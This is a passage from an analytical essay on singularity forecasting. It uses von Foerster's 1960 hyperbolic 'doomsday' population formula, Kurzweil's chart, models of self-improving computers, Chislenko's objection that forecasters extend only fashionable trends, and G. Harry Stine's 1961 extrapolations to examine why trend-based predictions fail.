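dx/dt = a × x²,

so that a quantity twice as large grows four times as fast. One step of algebra explains what happens next. Under this rule the reciprocal, 1/x, falls by the same amount, a, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount every year reaches zero on a definite date. Call that date T. As 1/x approaches zero, x grows without limit:

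x(t) = 1 / (a × (T − t)).

A hyperbolic growth curve rises without limit as it approaches a date T, which mathematicians call a pole. Each doubling takes half of the time remaining before T. If T is a hundred years away, the quantity doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12½, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century.

The best real example is about people rather than machines. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a short paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, since the animals compete for food and space. The three authors suggested that people are an exception. Human beings talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming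 natural hazards, and might grow faster for that reason. They let the growth rate rise with the population N as N^(1/k), where k was a number to be found from the data. That gives

N = K / (T − t)^k.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and used least squares, the standard method for finding the curve with the smallest squared errors. The result was

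N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The margins of error were 5.5 years on the date, 0.14 × 10^11 on K and 0.009 on k. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent, which is remarkable for a formula with three constants and two thousand years of data. With k so close to 1, this is nearly the simplest case described above. (The paper puts the next doubling at 0.445 of the time remaining, but its own constants give 0.503.)

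The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that November 13 was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the real population. The last real figure, for the weeks before the date, comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

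| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Annual growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | infinite |

For a generation, the formula's predictions looked too low. Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist, reported in *Science* in 1987 that world population was "Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms wrote in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still slightly ahead about halfway between 1960 and doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only in about 1993.

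### What ended the trend

The trend had broken much earlier. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the world's population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just after the formula appeared. By 1980 the population was growing at about 1.8 per cent a year, while the formula required 2.1 per cent and rising. But the actual population had moved ahead of the formula's prediction during the 1960s, and it stayed ahead until about 1993. Anyone who compared totals would have judged the forecast a success for three decades, though the assumption behind it had been failing for most of that time. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the failure more than ten years sooner.

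People began having fewer children. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is fair to the equation but a little unfair to the paper. In its last section, von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that holding the population steady would require a birth rate about half that of 1960, or just over two children per family. They imagined some deliberate control, which they called a "peoplo-stat". The world's birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, as Shendruk notes. It fell without a worldwide control system, though some governments, above all China's, pushed hard to lower it.

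The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster and his co-authors never expected growth to follow the formula all the way to its pole. He says they wrote tongue in cheek and thought that social, biological or ecological limits would break the trend first. This seems right, and it suggests that a hyperbola is better used to find a date by which the trend must have broken than to predict infinity. Roughly a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25 per cent a year, and from the end of 2022 the formula requires faster growth than that. So in 1960 anyone could have worked out that the curve would fail by about 2023, though not, from the curve alone, that it would fail thirty years earlier,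 or why.

The margin of 5.5 years is also less reliable than it seems, because it assumes that the formula has the right form and only its constants are uncertain. *End of the world in 2026?* includes an interactive version of the model in which the reader can change the constants. Moving doomsday to about 2100 and raising k to 1.17 still gives a tolerable fit, though a looser one. The curve also means little outside the range of the data. When the authors ran it backwards for fun, they dated the first human being to some 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

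Demographers forecast population from births and deaths at each age, so the formula's infinity on 13 November 2026 did not stop their predictions. They disagree about when the population will peak, but a large disagreement about a date sixty years away is ordinary. The UN's 2024 projections have the population peaking in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion. A Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), describes a newer model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague, with a peak of 9 billion in 2056. By their estimate, 2026 may be the first year in which the world's women have too few children to replace their own generation.

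By the early 1990s, world population had passed a singularity in Vinge's sense of a place where a smooth simple model fails. People then needed a more complicated description, but one already existed, and it worked.

### Counting back from the present

Kelly gave the most attention to Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in natural and human history. The horizontal axis shows how many years before the present each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each equal step is a tenfold change. The events fall close to a straight line.

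The line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years short of the present. The blogger Kevin Drum, in *the singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), extended it and asked why the singularity wasn't then "right on our doorstep" instead of forty years away. Kurzweil answered by email that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that a proper one would show time on an ordinary scale. He had a point, although the chart was his own. On a logarithmic scale of years before the present, the present lies infinitely far to the right, because no number of divisions by ten reaches zero. The line leads to "now" simply because the chart counts years back from now.

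Kelly concluded in The Technium that the line would have pointed to the viewer's own time in any century. Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same chart in 1800, would have found the singularity arriving in 1800. (Franklin had died in 1790, but the argument doesn't need him.)

Kelly mistook the straight line for exponential growth, which gives a straight line only when the vertical axis alone is logarithmic. When both axes are logarithmic and time counts back from a fixed date, a straight line that falls at this slope means that the gaps between events shrink in proportion to the time remaining. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date at which a hyperbola becomes infinite is the same for every observer. Von Foerster and his colleagues had made this calculation for population. They reckoned that Charlemagne, using the evidence available in his day, could have worked out the date of doomsday to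 within 300 years, Elizabeth I in hers to within 110 and Napoleon in his to within 30. None of them would have expected it in their own reign.

Franklin's chart would test whether the events follow a hyperbola with its pole near 2029. If they do, a chart that counts back from 1800 should bend, because the gaps between events will stop shrinking well short of zero, with 229 years left before the pole. If the line runs straight to 1800 instead, the more likely explanation is that people list recent events in finer detail than old ones. Only events from the last few thousand years could settle the question, because 229 years is only about 0.02 per cent of the time since an event a million years ago.

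In 2018 the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev recognized Kurzweil's curve as a hyperbola. The one that fitted it best goes to infinity in 2029. A separate list of turning points by the physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027, and the population formula gives 2026 or 2027. The agreement among the three data sets looks striking. Korotayev thought the date marks an inflection, after which the long acceleration turns into a long slowdown. He did not conclude that progress would become infinite, or even unusually fast.

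I doubt the agreement carries much weight, to be

 honest, because the position of each pole depends almost entirely on the last few entries in the list. Those are the ones where the person compiling it has the most freedom to choose. And population, the only one of the three that anyone can simply count, left its curve more than thirty years before the date.

### Equations for machines that improve machines

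Hyperbolic growth requires something that keeps raising the growth rate. In technology, the usual candidate is machines taking over the research that improves machines. The roboticist Moravec worked through equations for this in an exchange with Vinge and Kurzweil. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and let V be the speed of the computers, in convenient units.

While people do the research, suppose they add to knowledge at a steady rate, so that W = t. Suppose also that each new piece of knowledge makes computers faster by the same percentage, so that V = e^W. Then V = e^t, the familiar exponential growth in computer speed. Now hand the research over to the computers, so that knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

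dW/dt = V = e^W.

The solution is V = 1/(T − t). Speed becomes infinite on a definite date.

The date disappears under some other assumptions about how computer speed depends on knowledge. If speed is merely proportional to knowledge, so that V = W, then dW/dt = W and growth stays exponential for ever. If speed rises only with the square root of knowledge, then dW/dt = √W, and computers gain the same amount of speed every year. Machines are improving machines in each case, but an advance in knowledge adds a different amount of speed. Charts of past computer speeds can't show which assumption is right, because people were doing the research, and a steady exponential could have come from steady research with large gains in speed or from rapidly growing research with smaller ones.

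Yudkowsky argued for explosive growth in 1996. He wrote that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once the workers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. He has since described everything he wrote up to 2002 as obsolete. Bostrom's 2014 model also produced a curve that reaches infinity at a finite time, but he conceded that some of its assumptions would fail as the machine neared the physical limits of computing.

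Measurements might do better than assumptions. In February 2026 Cam Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress, half as a joke but with a sensible method:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a dollar buys
- the time between releases of leading models
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI
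- the share of code that AI writes, according to figures for the programming assistant Copilot

A hyperbola with its pole very far away is almost indistinguishable from a straight line. If the data are roughly straight, the fit keeps improving as the pole moves later, and the search returns the last date the researcher allowed. Pedersen therefore accepted a date only if the fit was best at some finite year and got worse beyond it. Of the five measures, only the count of papers passed, with a pole in 2034. When Pedersen corrected errors that a reader had found in three of the exam scores, the date did not change, because the scores had never affected it.

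Pedersen's curve fits are good evidence that these measures had no visible pole in early 2026. Pedersen concluded that people are getting excited at an accelerating rate while machines improve at a constant one, but the fits don't show that machine progress was slow or steady. Exam scores cannot pass 100 per cent, so they could never have gone to infinity. There were only two data points for Copilot, and a curve with two adjustable constants will fit any two points. Pedersen took logarithms of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line through them represents exponential growth.

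### Does the literal meaning matter?

A 2023 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* argues that these difficulties create a dilemma for anyone who expects a singularity soon. If they mean the word literally, they are talking about the pole of a hyperbola, an artefact of the formula that turns up in theory but probably never in nature. If they mean it as a metaphor for an enormous transformation, they are usually relying on exponential trends, but a logistic curve, which levels off, also fits the same data. If they mean neither, they have to admit that the word means nothing, and the paper recommends giving it up.

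The 1960 formula supports the literal half of this about as well as any example could. The other half is true of the data but proves less than it seems to, because a transformation doesn't require a trend to continue for ever. If machines pass the best human minds in 2040, an end to hardware improvement in 2060 would not affect Vinge's argument. His argument would be weakened if progress levelled off before machines reached that point.

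Vinge never took the literal side of this dilemma. He had told his critics in 1998 that he did not mean anything would become infinite, and he then reduced his position to two claims that don't involve a curve. The dilemma therefore doesn't apply to his definition, though it does apply to his dates, which he based on hardware trends.

Vinge had seen that weakness himself. In his reply to More, he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that the singularity would never come. The analyst's explanation would be a rule that Vinge called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the most that a software system can achieve rises only with the *logarithm* of the power of its hardware. Vinge didn't put the rule forward as true, and he admitted that he had no way to measure what software achieves. If the rule held, hardware power could keep doubling for decades, growing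 as e^(rt), while what people could do with it rose only with the logarithm, rt, which increases by the same small amount each year. A forecaster could then predict hardware perfectly and still misjudge what people would be able to do with it.

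## What is the objection that forecasters extend only the trends they know?

The trend-selection objection holds that the future looks unpredictable partly because of what forecasters choose to measure, and that better choices would let them predict further ahead. Under Murphy's Counterpoint, for example, anyone who forecast only hardware would be tracking the wrong quantity. Chislenko thought forecasters made this kind of mistake all the time.

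### Thirty-four invitations

Chislenko made the objection in the exchange that Hanson organized in 1998. Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the thousands of earlier conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one point for long. He wanted everyone to discuss one person's version of the idea, so he drew up a list of 34 people, himself included, to comment on Vinge's writings. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) limited each person to 1,500 words. Thirteen of them wrote something. The people who wrote nothing included Good, whose idea of an intelligence explosion Vinge had borrowed, as well as Moravec, Kelly, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

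Vinge answered the comments in writing. Then, from 6 to 20 September, he debated on the Extropians list with the commenters and anyone else who wanted to join. Fifteen posts from that debate appeared alongside the comments, but none addresses Chislenko's point about trends. Vinge's short written reply is the only published response to it from the exchange.

Chislenko also published the exchange. More (1998), in *New Main Editor for Extropy Online*, had handed him the Extropians' web magazine in April, and the comments and replies came out there in early November. To attract readers, Chislenko (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, asked whether the world's development would "reach an infinite speed around 2030" or merely speed up beyond human comprehension, although Vinge had disclaimed infinite speed in his published replies and Chislenko himself no longer expected either to happen at a single point. Fifteen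 years later, the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* included eight of the comments, Chislenko's among them, as a chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

### From population to computer memory

Chislenko began with his own example, writing that his favourite factors to watch had changed several times in 25 years, as had his idea of where the whole process was heading.

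He then pointed out that every prediction has an observer, who selects some parameters of a system and estimates their values at some future time. Another observer could select different parameters of the same system. He allowed that people might predict population, the weather or oil prices with some accuracy, but he thought these figures no longer reflected the progress of civilization.

Chislenko thought it natural that observers pay most attention to the parameters that are "just about to peak", since those are the hottest trends. At first they watched population, which for some time followed the hyperbolic formula of 1960. When its growth slowed, they started plotting energy consumption, which slowed as well. Then they turned to expansion into space and, before that had slowed, to computer memory and speed.

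Each new favourite parameter also changes how people read the past. He wrote that, in the excitement, the whole history of the world looks like preparation for the explosion of this one parameter, and everyone forgets that they were just as excited about a different one yesterday. Someone who plots energy will see fire, the water wheel and the steam engine as the great milestones, while someone who plots computing will see writing, the abacus and the transistor. Both can draw an impressive curve that leads up to the present.

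Finally, these charts omit how ideas, technologies and social arrangements act on one another. Chislenko believed that the development of civilization depends on these interactions, and that nobody had a relevant model of the system. Most people had never tried to understand it, and the rest had caught only glimpses. He concluded that the future is already unpredictable to most people. It will go on looking about equally confusing to them, and will seem to change faster or slower depending on "which irrelevant parameters they may choose to track".

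Chislenko partly accepted the pace explanation. He expected periods of increasingly fast growth that would keep outpacing unaided human analysis, but he thought research organizations might build more and more accurate models of the whole system and so predict its behaviour better than anyone before them. On this view, ignorance of the future is partly a lack of models, which people can reduce by building better ones, whereas on Vinge's view no one who stays merely human can see past the wall.

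The novelist David Brin gave a similar list in his comment, but of hopes instead of measures. People had pinned their dreams of transcendence on nuclear power in the 1950s, on space colonies in the 1970s and 1980s, and most recently on encryption and online anonymity. Brin traced this to a longing found in all cultures. He then showed the same longing himself by declaring a singularity highly likely because the alternative was too awful to accept. Vinge replied that he suspected a similar motive in himself, and that he had probably come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. So forecasters may favour a trend because it is steep or because they like where it leads, and both reasons can easily apply at once.

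### A horizon belongs to someone

Chislenko proposed replacing the term "singularity" with "Concept Horizon". He wrote that such a horizon depends on the observer and has many possible points of entry, so a doctor may see far ahead in medicine but hardly at all in finance.

Chislenko had been using the phrase "concept horizon" since 1992, when he asked in *Drifting Identities* how far he could evolve without ceasing to be himself. He described a person as a point moving through a space of possible states. An "evaluator" is a function that assigns the same identity to a whole region of that space, so under that evaluator the person remains the same until the point crosses the region's border. The border might lie beyond "my current concept horizon", and he could then feel, for the time being, that his identity was eternal. He thought that for someone who keeps growing, the border would probably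 keep moving away, so the person would never experience crossing it.

A forecaster's chart resembles this evaluator. It reduces the world's countless features at any moment to a few numbers. Imagine two worlds with the same population, energy use and computing power. A chemist in one of them is about to find a very cheap way to store electricity, and nobody in the other is. Both worlds occupy the same point on the chart, so no method of extending its curves could predict that they will diverge.

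Chislenko had also seen an upheaval that affected people very differently. In a message to the Extropians list in February 1998, he called the end of the Soviet system a "mini-singularity". Dissidents had sacrificed a great deal to bring it about, and then watched officials, the military, industry and the mafia seize the opportunities because they were better placed to exploit them. He called his own escape abroad "a little personal singularity". In *Current Futurist Thought*, Mishka, an admirer of Chislenko, takes the idea that a singularity depends on the observer to its extreme, writing that it would not be a singularity for an identity that transforms itself fast enough. Vinge's comparison with the embryo and the child is the obvious answer, since it is doubtful whether the same identity would survive that transformation.

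The idea of a concept horizon also makes the trend-selection objection less of a criticism of forecasters. A forecaster who ignores an available measure has been careless, or at least unlucky, but even a careful forecaster in 1900 could not have tracked the amount of software in the world, because nobody had the concept. When a variable is missing for that reason, Chislenko's explanation comes close to Vinge's, because the forecaster lacks an idea that some later mind will have.

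### Three faults that can occur separately

Chislenko ran together three complaints about forecasters. They choose a trend near its peak, they leave variables out, and they project without a mechanism.

The harm from choosing a trend near its peak is easiest to see on a logistic curve, the S-shape that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. In its simplest form,

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−t)),

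where K is the ceiling. The growth rate, as a fraction of the quantity's current size, is 1 − x/K. It starts close to 1 per unit of time and falls towards zero as the quantity nears its ceiling. At the midpoint, t = 0, the quantity has reached half the ceiling and the growth rate is 0.5. Suppose a forecaster measures that rate correctly and assumes it will last. For four time units later she predicts

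0.5K × e^(0.5 × 4) = 3.7K.

The true value will be K / (1 + e^(−4)), or 0.98K. Her forecast is nearly four times too high, even though her data were correct. If she had used the growth rate from the early years, she would have predicted 27K. Straight-line extrapolation, as Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future* calls it, adds the same amount in each unit of time. It does better here, giving 1.5K, but that is still 50% above the ceiling.

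The size of the forecaster's error depends on when she starts. In each row of the table, she uses the same exponential method to forecast four units ahead from a different starting point.

| Starting time | Share of ceiling already reached | Forecast | True value | Forecast divided by true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 0.13K | 0.12K | 1.1 |
| −4 | 2% | 0.91K | 0.50K | 1.8 |
| −2 | 12% | 4.0K | 0.88K | 4.6 |
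| 0 | 50% | 3.7K | 0.98K | 3.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.4K | 1.00K | 1.4 |

Whether Chislenko was right about this depends on what makes people notice a trend. If they notice a quantity when it is growing by the largest amount each year, they notice a logistic curve at its midpoint, where the method does badly. If they respond to high percentage growth instead, they could notice it very early, when a forecast over the same distance is only about 10% too high. Chislenko gave no evidence either way.

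The falling growth rate gives a careful forecaster some warning. By the midpoint it has fallen by half, which good data should reveal. But at t = −2, where the forecast is the worst in the table, the rate has fallen by only 12 per cent, which anyone could mistake for noise.

Omitting a variable is a different fault, because it can ruin a forecast even when every tracked measure behaves as expected. Suppose that in 1990 a postal planner had forecast letter volume from the growth of population and income. Even if both had grown as she expected, email would have made her forecast wrong. In *Failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) reviewed past expectations of how information technology would affect traffic and transport, and drew from them seven features that point to pitfalls and neglected aspects. An omitted variable can make a forecast too high or too low, whereas extrapolating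 a logistic curve exponentially always makes it too high.

Chislenko wrote that extending a trend without analysing what drives it is "just a mental exercise". His examples included the population formula and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. A child one metre tall would get there in less than twelve years. The mistake is obvious because everyone knows that children stop growing. Forecasters often lack the equivalent knowledge about a new technology, even when they have its growth curve.

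Chislenko was a little hard on the population formula, since von Foerster and his colleagues did propose a mechanism, human cooperation, though it soon stopped governing growth. So a mechanism doesn't make a forecast reliable unless somebody checks it. In the September debate, Hanson checked Yudkowsky's argument that computers would speed up their own improvement. He reasoned that if the speed of progress depended on the amount of thinking devoted to hardware, the doubling time should already have become much shorter as more people worked on it. He didn't believe that it had, and he asked whether anyone had the figures. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation.

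Sandberg's comment shows how thinking about mechanisms can help a forecaster. He asked what kept Moore's law going, and named the industry's expectations, the spread of computers into new uses and software's demand for computing power. He then considered what would happen if the next generation of tiny components arrived ten years late. He wrote that the same pressures might weaken, or might push engineers to use many processors in parallel instead of ever more powerful single ones. The industry did move towards parallel processors, which a forecaster could not have inferred from a chart of processor speeds.

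Chislenko (1997) had tried the method himself a year earlier, in *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture*. He dismissed most ideas about technological progress as "surface observations regarding temporary phenomena", and asked what functions tools perform for people and what each improvement makes scarce. For example, once transport is cheap, the difficulty is knowing what to send where. Cheap communication solves that problem, but people soon have more messages than they can sort. He therefore expected the next great development to be machinery that directs information according to its meaning. He made this good prediction without using a growth curve.

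His other predictions in the essay were uneven. He thought small flying robots might be able to deliver goods and observe remote places within five to ten years, and warned that people could use them for spying and "anonymous killing from the air". All of that has happened, though mostly later than he suggested. He expected most homes to have a link good enough for high-quality video within a decade or two, which was about right for rich countries. He also predicted that cheap communication would make national states disappear, which has not happened. His reasoning was plausible but left out other variables, because governments have sources of power that don't depend on slow communications.

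### Vinge's answer

Vinge quoted the sentence about parameters that are just about to peak, wrote "This is true," and extended the point to engineering. When progress is poor in one area, such as battery life, engineers try to compensate with the big gains they are making in another, such as logic hardware, so the fashionable trend attracts effort as well as attention.

Vinge then made an exception for computing. He wrote that powerful computation was plausibly connected to the creation of superhuman intelligence, which gave "some external, objective excuse" for treating hardware trends as specially important. If superhuman intelligence never came, he thought, people would find other things to be enthusiastic about, but progress would run along narrower paths. He was exploring that possibility in his stories about the "Slow Zone", a region of the galaxy where such minds cannot exist. Many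 fine things happen there, but technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, and humanity looks back on the late twentieth century as the "era of failed dreams".

This is a fair answer to the charge that he had chosen computing because it was exciting. His reason for watching hardware would have applied just as well if hardware had been improving slowly. It doesn't show that hardware was far from its ceiling, but computing turned out to be nowhere near its peak in 1998. Chislenko expected people to lose interest in it soon, as they had in energy and space, but people who forecast AI still count chips nearly thirty years later.

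In 1993 Vinge dated the singularity by asking when hardware would be powerful enough, so he needed the curve only to cross a threshold and did not have to predict its height. If the threshold lies at 90 per cent of the ceiling, the forecaster at the midpoint of the logistic correctly expects the curve to reach it, but she expects this in 1.2 time units and it takes 2.2. If the threshold lies at 110 per cent of the ceiling, she expects the curve to reach it in 1.6 units, and it never does. Her data look the same in both cases, so Vinge's exception rests on a guess that the ceiling is above the threshold.

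Vinge's answer is weakest against the charge of leaving variables out. In his comment, Chislenko wrote that if people could model the intelligence of a small insect in 1998, then forty years later, with a million times the memory and speed, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". A million-fold increase in forty years is a doubling every two years, so Chislenko was accepting Vinge's hardware trend in full. He argued that anything better would require better design methods, which slow human beings would have to invent unless the methods could evolve automatically. Vinge doesn't mention the insects in his reply.

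Both men were partly right. Today's computers can do many things that no insect can, so the hardware was worth tracking. But faster machines running the programs of 1998 would not have been able to do these things, and researchers had to find different methods.

Vinge took the missing variable more seriously in his reply to More, where he named a sign to watch for that had nothing to do with hardware speed. He would bet against a singularity if people went on building systems by conventional software engineering, in which designers specify what every part will do. He would bet on one if the best results on very powerful hardware began to come from unpredictable methods like those of biology, and he thought that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms. Engineers now train the leading AI systems, which they call neural networks, instead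 of writing out their behaviour line by line. In mid-September, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes on the mailing list. He thought the most likely was a very sudden take-off in networks of many small devices, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people never got beyond software engineering and failed to manage complexity.

He only partly explained the mechanism. The link between computation and intelligence explains why hardware growth would have large effects, but not why it would continue. To argue that it would, he relied on the smoothness of the past curve, as Chislenko had complained that people do.

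Chislenko's objection applies to the predicted date of the singularity and to the belief that it will be one sudden event. It doesn't affect the argument that people can't predict what a greater mind will do, because that argument doesn't depend on which trends forecasters track. In response to Vinge's claim about what follows the singularity, Chislenko offers only the hope that models of the whole system will improve.

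### What would tell the explanations apart?

If forecasts fail because change is too fast, errors should grow as change speeds up, even on measures that forecasters chose well and understand. If they fail because forecasters extend only the trends they know, forecasts of those measures should hold up, and most surprises should come from things that nobody tracked.

| | Well-chosen measures | Things nobody tracked | Would choosing better measures help? |
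|---|---|---|---|
| Pace explanation | Errors grow as change speeds up | Errors grow here too | A little |
| Trend-selection objection | Errors stay small | Most surprises occur here | A great deal |
| Greater-mind explanation | Forecasts fail once superhuman minds control the outcome | The same | No |

A researcher could test the pace explanation by fixing a list of measures and collecting forecasts of them from several decades, all made for, say, five years ahead. The researcher would have to express errors as ratios, because a quantity that has grown a thousandfold will produce larger absolute errors even if forecasters are as skilful as ever. The list should also include measures that nobody found exciting at the time. Fashionable measures might show large errors because forecasters made their predictions near the peak, and those errors would be mostly overestimates, in slow decades as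 well as fast ones.

The trend-selection objection is harder to test, because a measure that nobody tracked has no forecast to score. A researcher has to list the developments that turned out to matter and count how many appear in any earlier forecast. Reviews of past forecasts often start from the forecasts instead. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), lists six reasons why statements about the future proved inaccurate, including a bias towards the status quo and "linear and exclusionary thinking". It covers only events that people expected but that never happened, and deliberately excludes those they missed, such as the Arab Spring and Brexit. Such a review can identify trends that forecasters extended too far, but it can't measure how much they overlooked.

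The two causes can also act together. Suppose a forecaster can follow 20 measures and 40 matter, so she covers half of them. If rapid change raises the number that matter to 80, she covers a quarter, though her judgement is as good as before. Someone who only counted surprises would attribute them to her choice of measures, when the underlying cause was the pace of change. Her errors on the fixed list would help distinguish the two, because they should stay small if her only difficulty is that there is too much to follow.

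### Knowing afterwards which trend mattered

The main weakness of the trend-selection objection is that people often learn which trend mattered only after the event. Whenever a forecast fails, a critic can find some measure the forecaster should have watched. The objection helps the next forecaster only if the critic can name the neglected measure in advance.

A forecaster with no theory to guide her choice of measures is unlikely to pick the ones that will matter. Suppose that 200 measures might matter over the next twenty years and that five of them will. If she tracks ten at random, she has slightly less than one chance in four of including even one of the five. She can improve her chances by tracking more, but then she must interpret dozens of curves that point in different directions.

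Chislenko suggested that people watch non-numeric indicators of "cognitive strength, architectural stability, and dynamic potential" for the world's technology and society taken together. These may well be the right things to care about, but he didn't explain how anyone would observe them, so two forecasters who disagreed about the world's architectural stability couldn't settle the question. Like the people he criticized, he also misjudged a trend. He thought that extra computing had already stopped improving weather forecasts, but meteorologists have since gained roughly a day of useful warning per decade.

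A 2012 post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, restated the objection and called the fault "generalizing from one trend." Its author compared it to judging all people by the one you know best. Someone very familiar with a single trend extends it as if nothing else mattered, and goes wrong unless that trend does come to dominate. The author was thinking of 1980s fiction in which Japanese corporations run the world, and advised against relying on one trend or even one group of trends.

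One reader of the post suggested that the habit persists because a good story has only one or two important ideas and a chain of causes that people can follow. More would confuse its audience. The future has no such limit, so a good story is usually a bad prediction. That would apply especially to a novelist who forecasts, and it suggests that some forecasters see more trends than they write about.

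The post's author also concedes that a trend sometimes does "eat the world". He notes that it is easy to find lists of people who badly underestimated a new technology, and hard to say when a trend will stop. If it were easy, investors would already be doing it, and the stock market would look very different. So advice to spread one's attention is good on average but wrong in the cases with the largest consequences. Vinge thought computing was one of those cases. Since most favourite trends fade, it is reasonable to ask him for a strong argument. His argument was the link from computation to superhuman intelligence, which he put in writing before anyone could know how it would turn out.

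## What did earlier forecasters miss by extending the trend of their day?

A forecast can fail because the forecaster extended a trend that later changed, or because something nobody was following changed the outcome. In his May 1961 article "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, made a clear set of forecasts that can now be checked. The editor Judith Merril reprinted part of the article as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*.

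### Infinite speed by 1982

Stine's simplest curve showed the highest speed people had travelled at. He started with a runner at 10 miles an hour in 30,000 BC and a rider at 30 in 2000 BC. Ships had reached 40 by 1800, and a train reached 128 in 1905. Aircraft went from 30 miles an hour in 1903 to twice the speed of sound by the early 1950s, and rockets followed. He noticed that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off near its practical limit. But a vehicle built on a new principle had always taken over, so the curve through all of them kept getting steeper.

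Stine then replotted the curve on different kinds of graph paper. It still bent upward on a logarithmic scale for speed, which straightens an exponential, and even when he added a reversed logarithmic scale for time, which can straighten a hyperbola. He expected the curve to become vertical in 1982, when crewed vehicles would achieve "near-infinite speeds", and worried that he was being too cautious. He had no idea how they would do it, but since the curve could not continue without a scientific breakthrough, he concluded that one must be on its way.

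He thought that all such curves would become vertical before 2000.

| Stine's curve | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of crewed vehicles | Near-infinite by 1982 | The record in 1982 was 24,791 miles an hour, which Apollo 10 had set in 1969 |
| Energy under one person's control | The output of the Sun by 1981 | All humanity together now uses about one 20-trillionth of that |
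| Life expectancy | People born after 2000 live for ever, barring accidents | The world average is about 73 years |
| Population | No room left on Earth early in the 21st century | 8.3 billion people, with growth slowing since the 1960s |
| Circuits in a computer | Perhaps four billion, his figure for the human brain, by 1970 | Large computers got there in the mid-1980s |

The computing forecast came closest, though it was about fifteen years early. The others failed because the trends they extended did not continue. Doubling a vehicle's speed takes four times the energy, and after the Moon landings few people wanted to pay for more speed. Airlines kept cutting fares, but their aircraft still cruise at about the same speed as in 1960. Stine also ignored the light-speed limit, which physicists had known about since 1905.

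Stine had already made something like the trend-selection objection. He criticized writers who let one factor advance "while everything else stood still", and he followed seven curves to avoid that mistake. The curves were even consistent with one another. Accelerating a 100-ton ship to 99.99 per cent of the speed of light takes about as much energy as 150 million megatons of TNT, which the Sun gives off in about two thousandths of a second, so one impossible curve would have supplied the energy that another required. Tracking more trends does little good if the forecaster extends them all in the same way.

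Stine had some reason to trust the speed curve. By his account, officers at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew it in 1953 and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape the Earth's gravity soon afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 escaped in January 1959. Cautious forecasters did much worse. Shortly after Sputnik, the director of the Fels Planetarium, I. M. Levitt, expected people to reach the Moon in about 2000. Early in 1958 *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and predicted the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980, but Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. By January 1960 *Look* had revised its forecasts to people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969, and both were correct.

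The Air Force forecast was a success for plain extrapolation, though Stine reported it only after it had come true. The officers also had information beyond the curve, because the Air Force was developing large rockets, and they drew the curve to win support for space flight. The extrapolation worked for four or five years ahead, but Stine extended it to twenty years.

### "Still too conservative"

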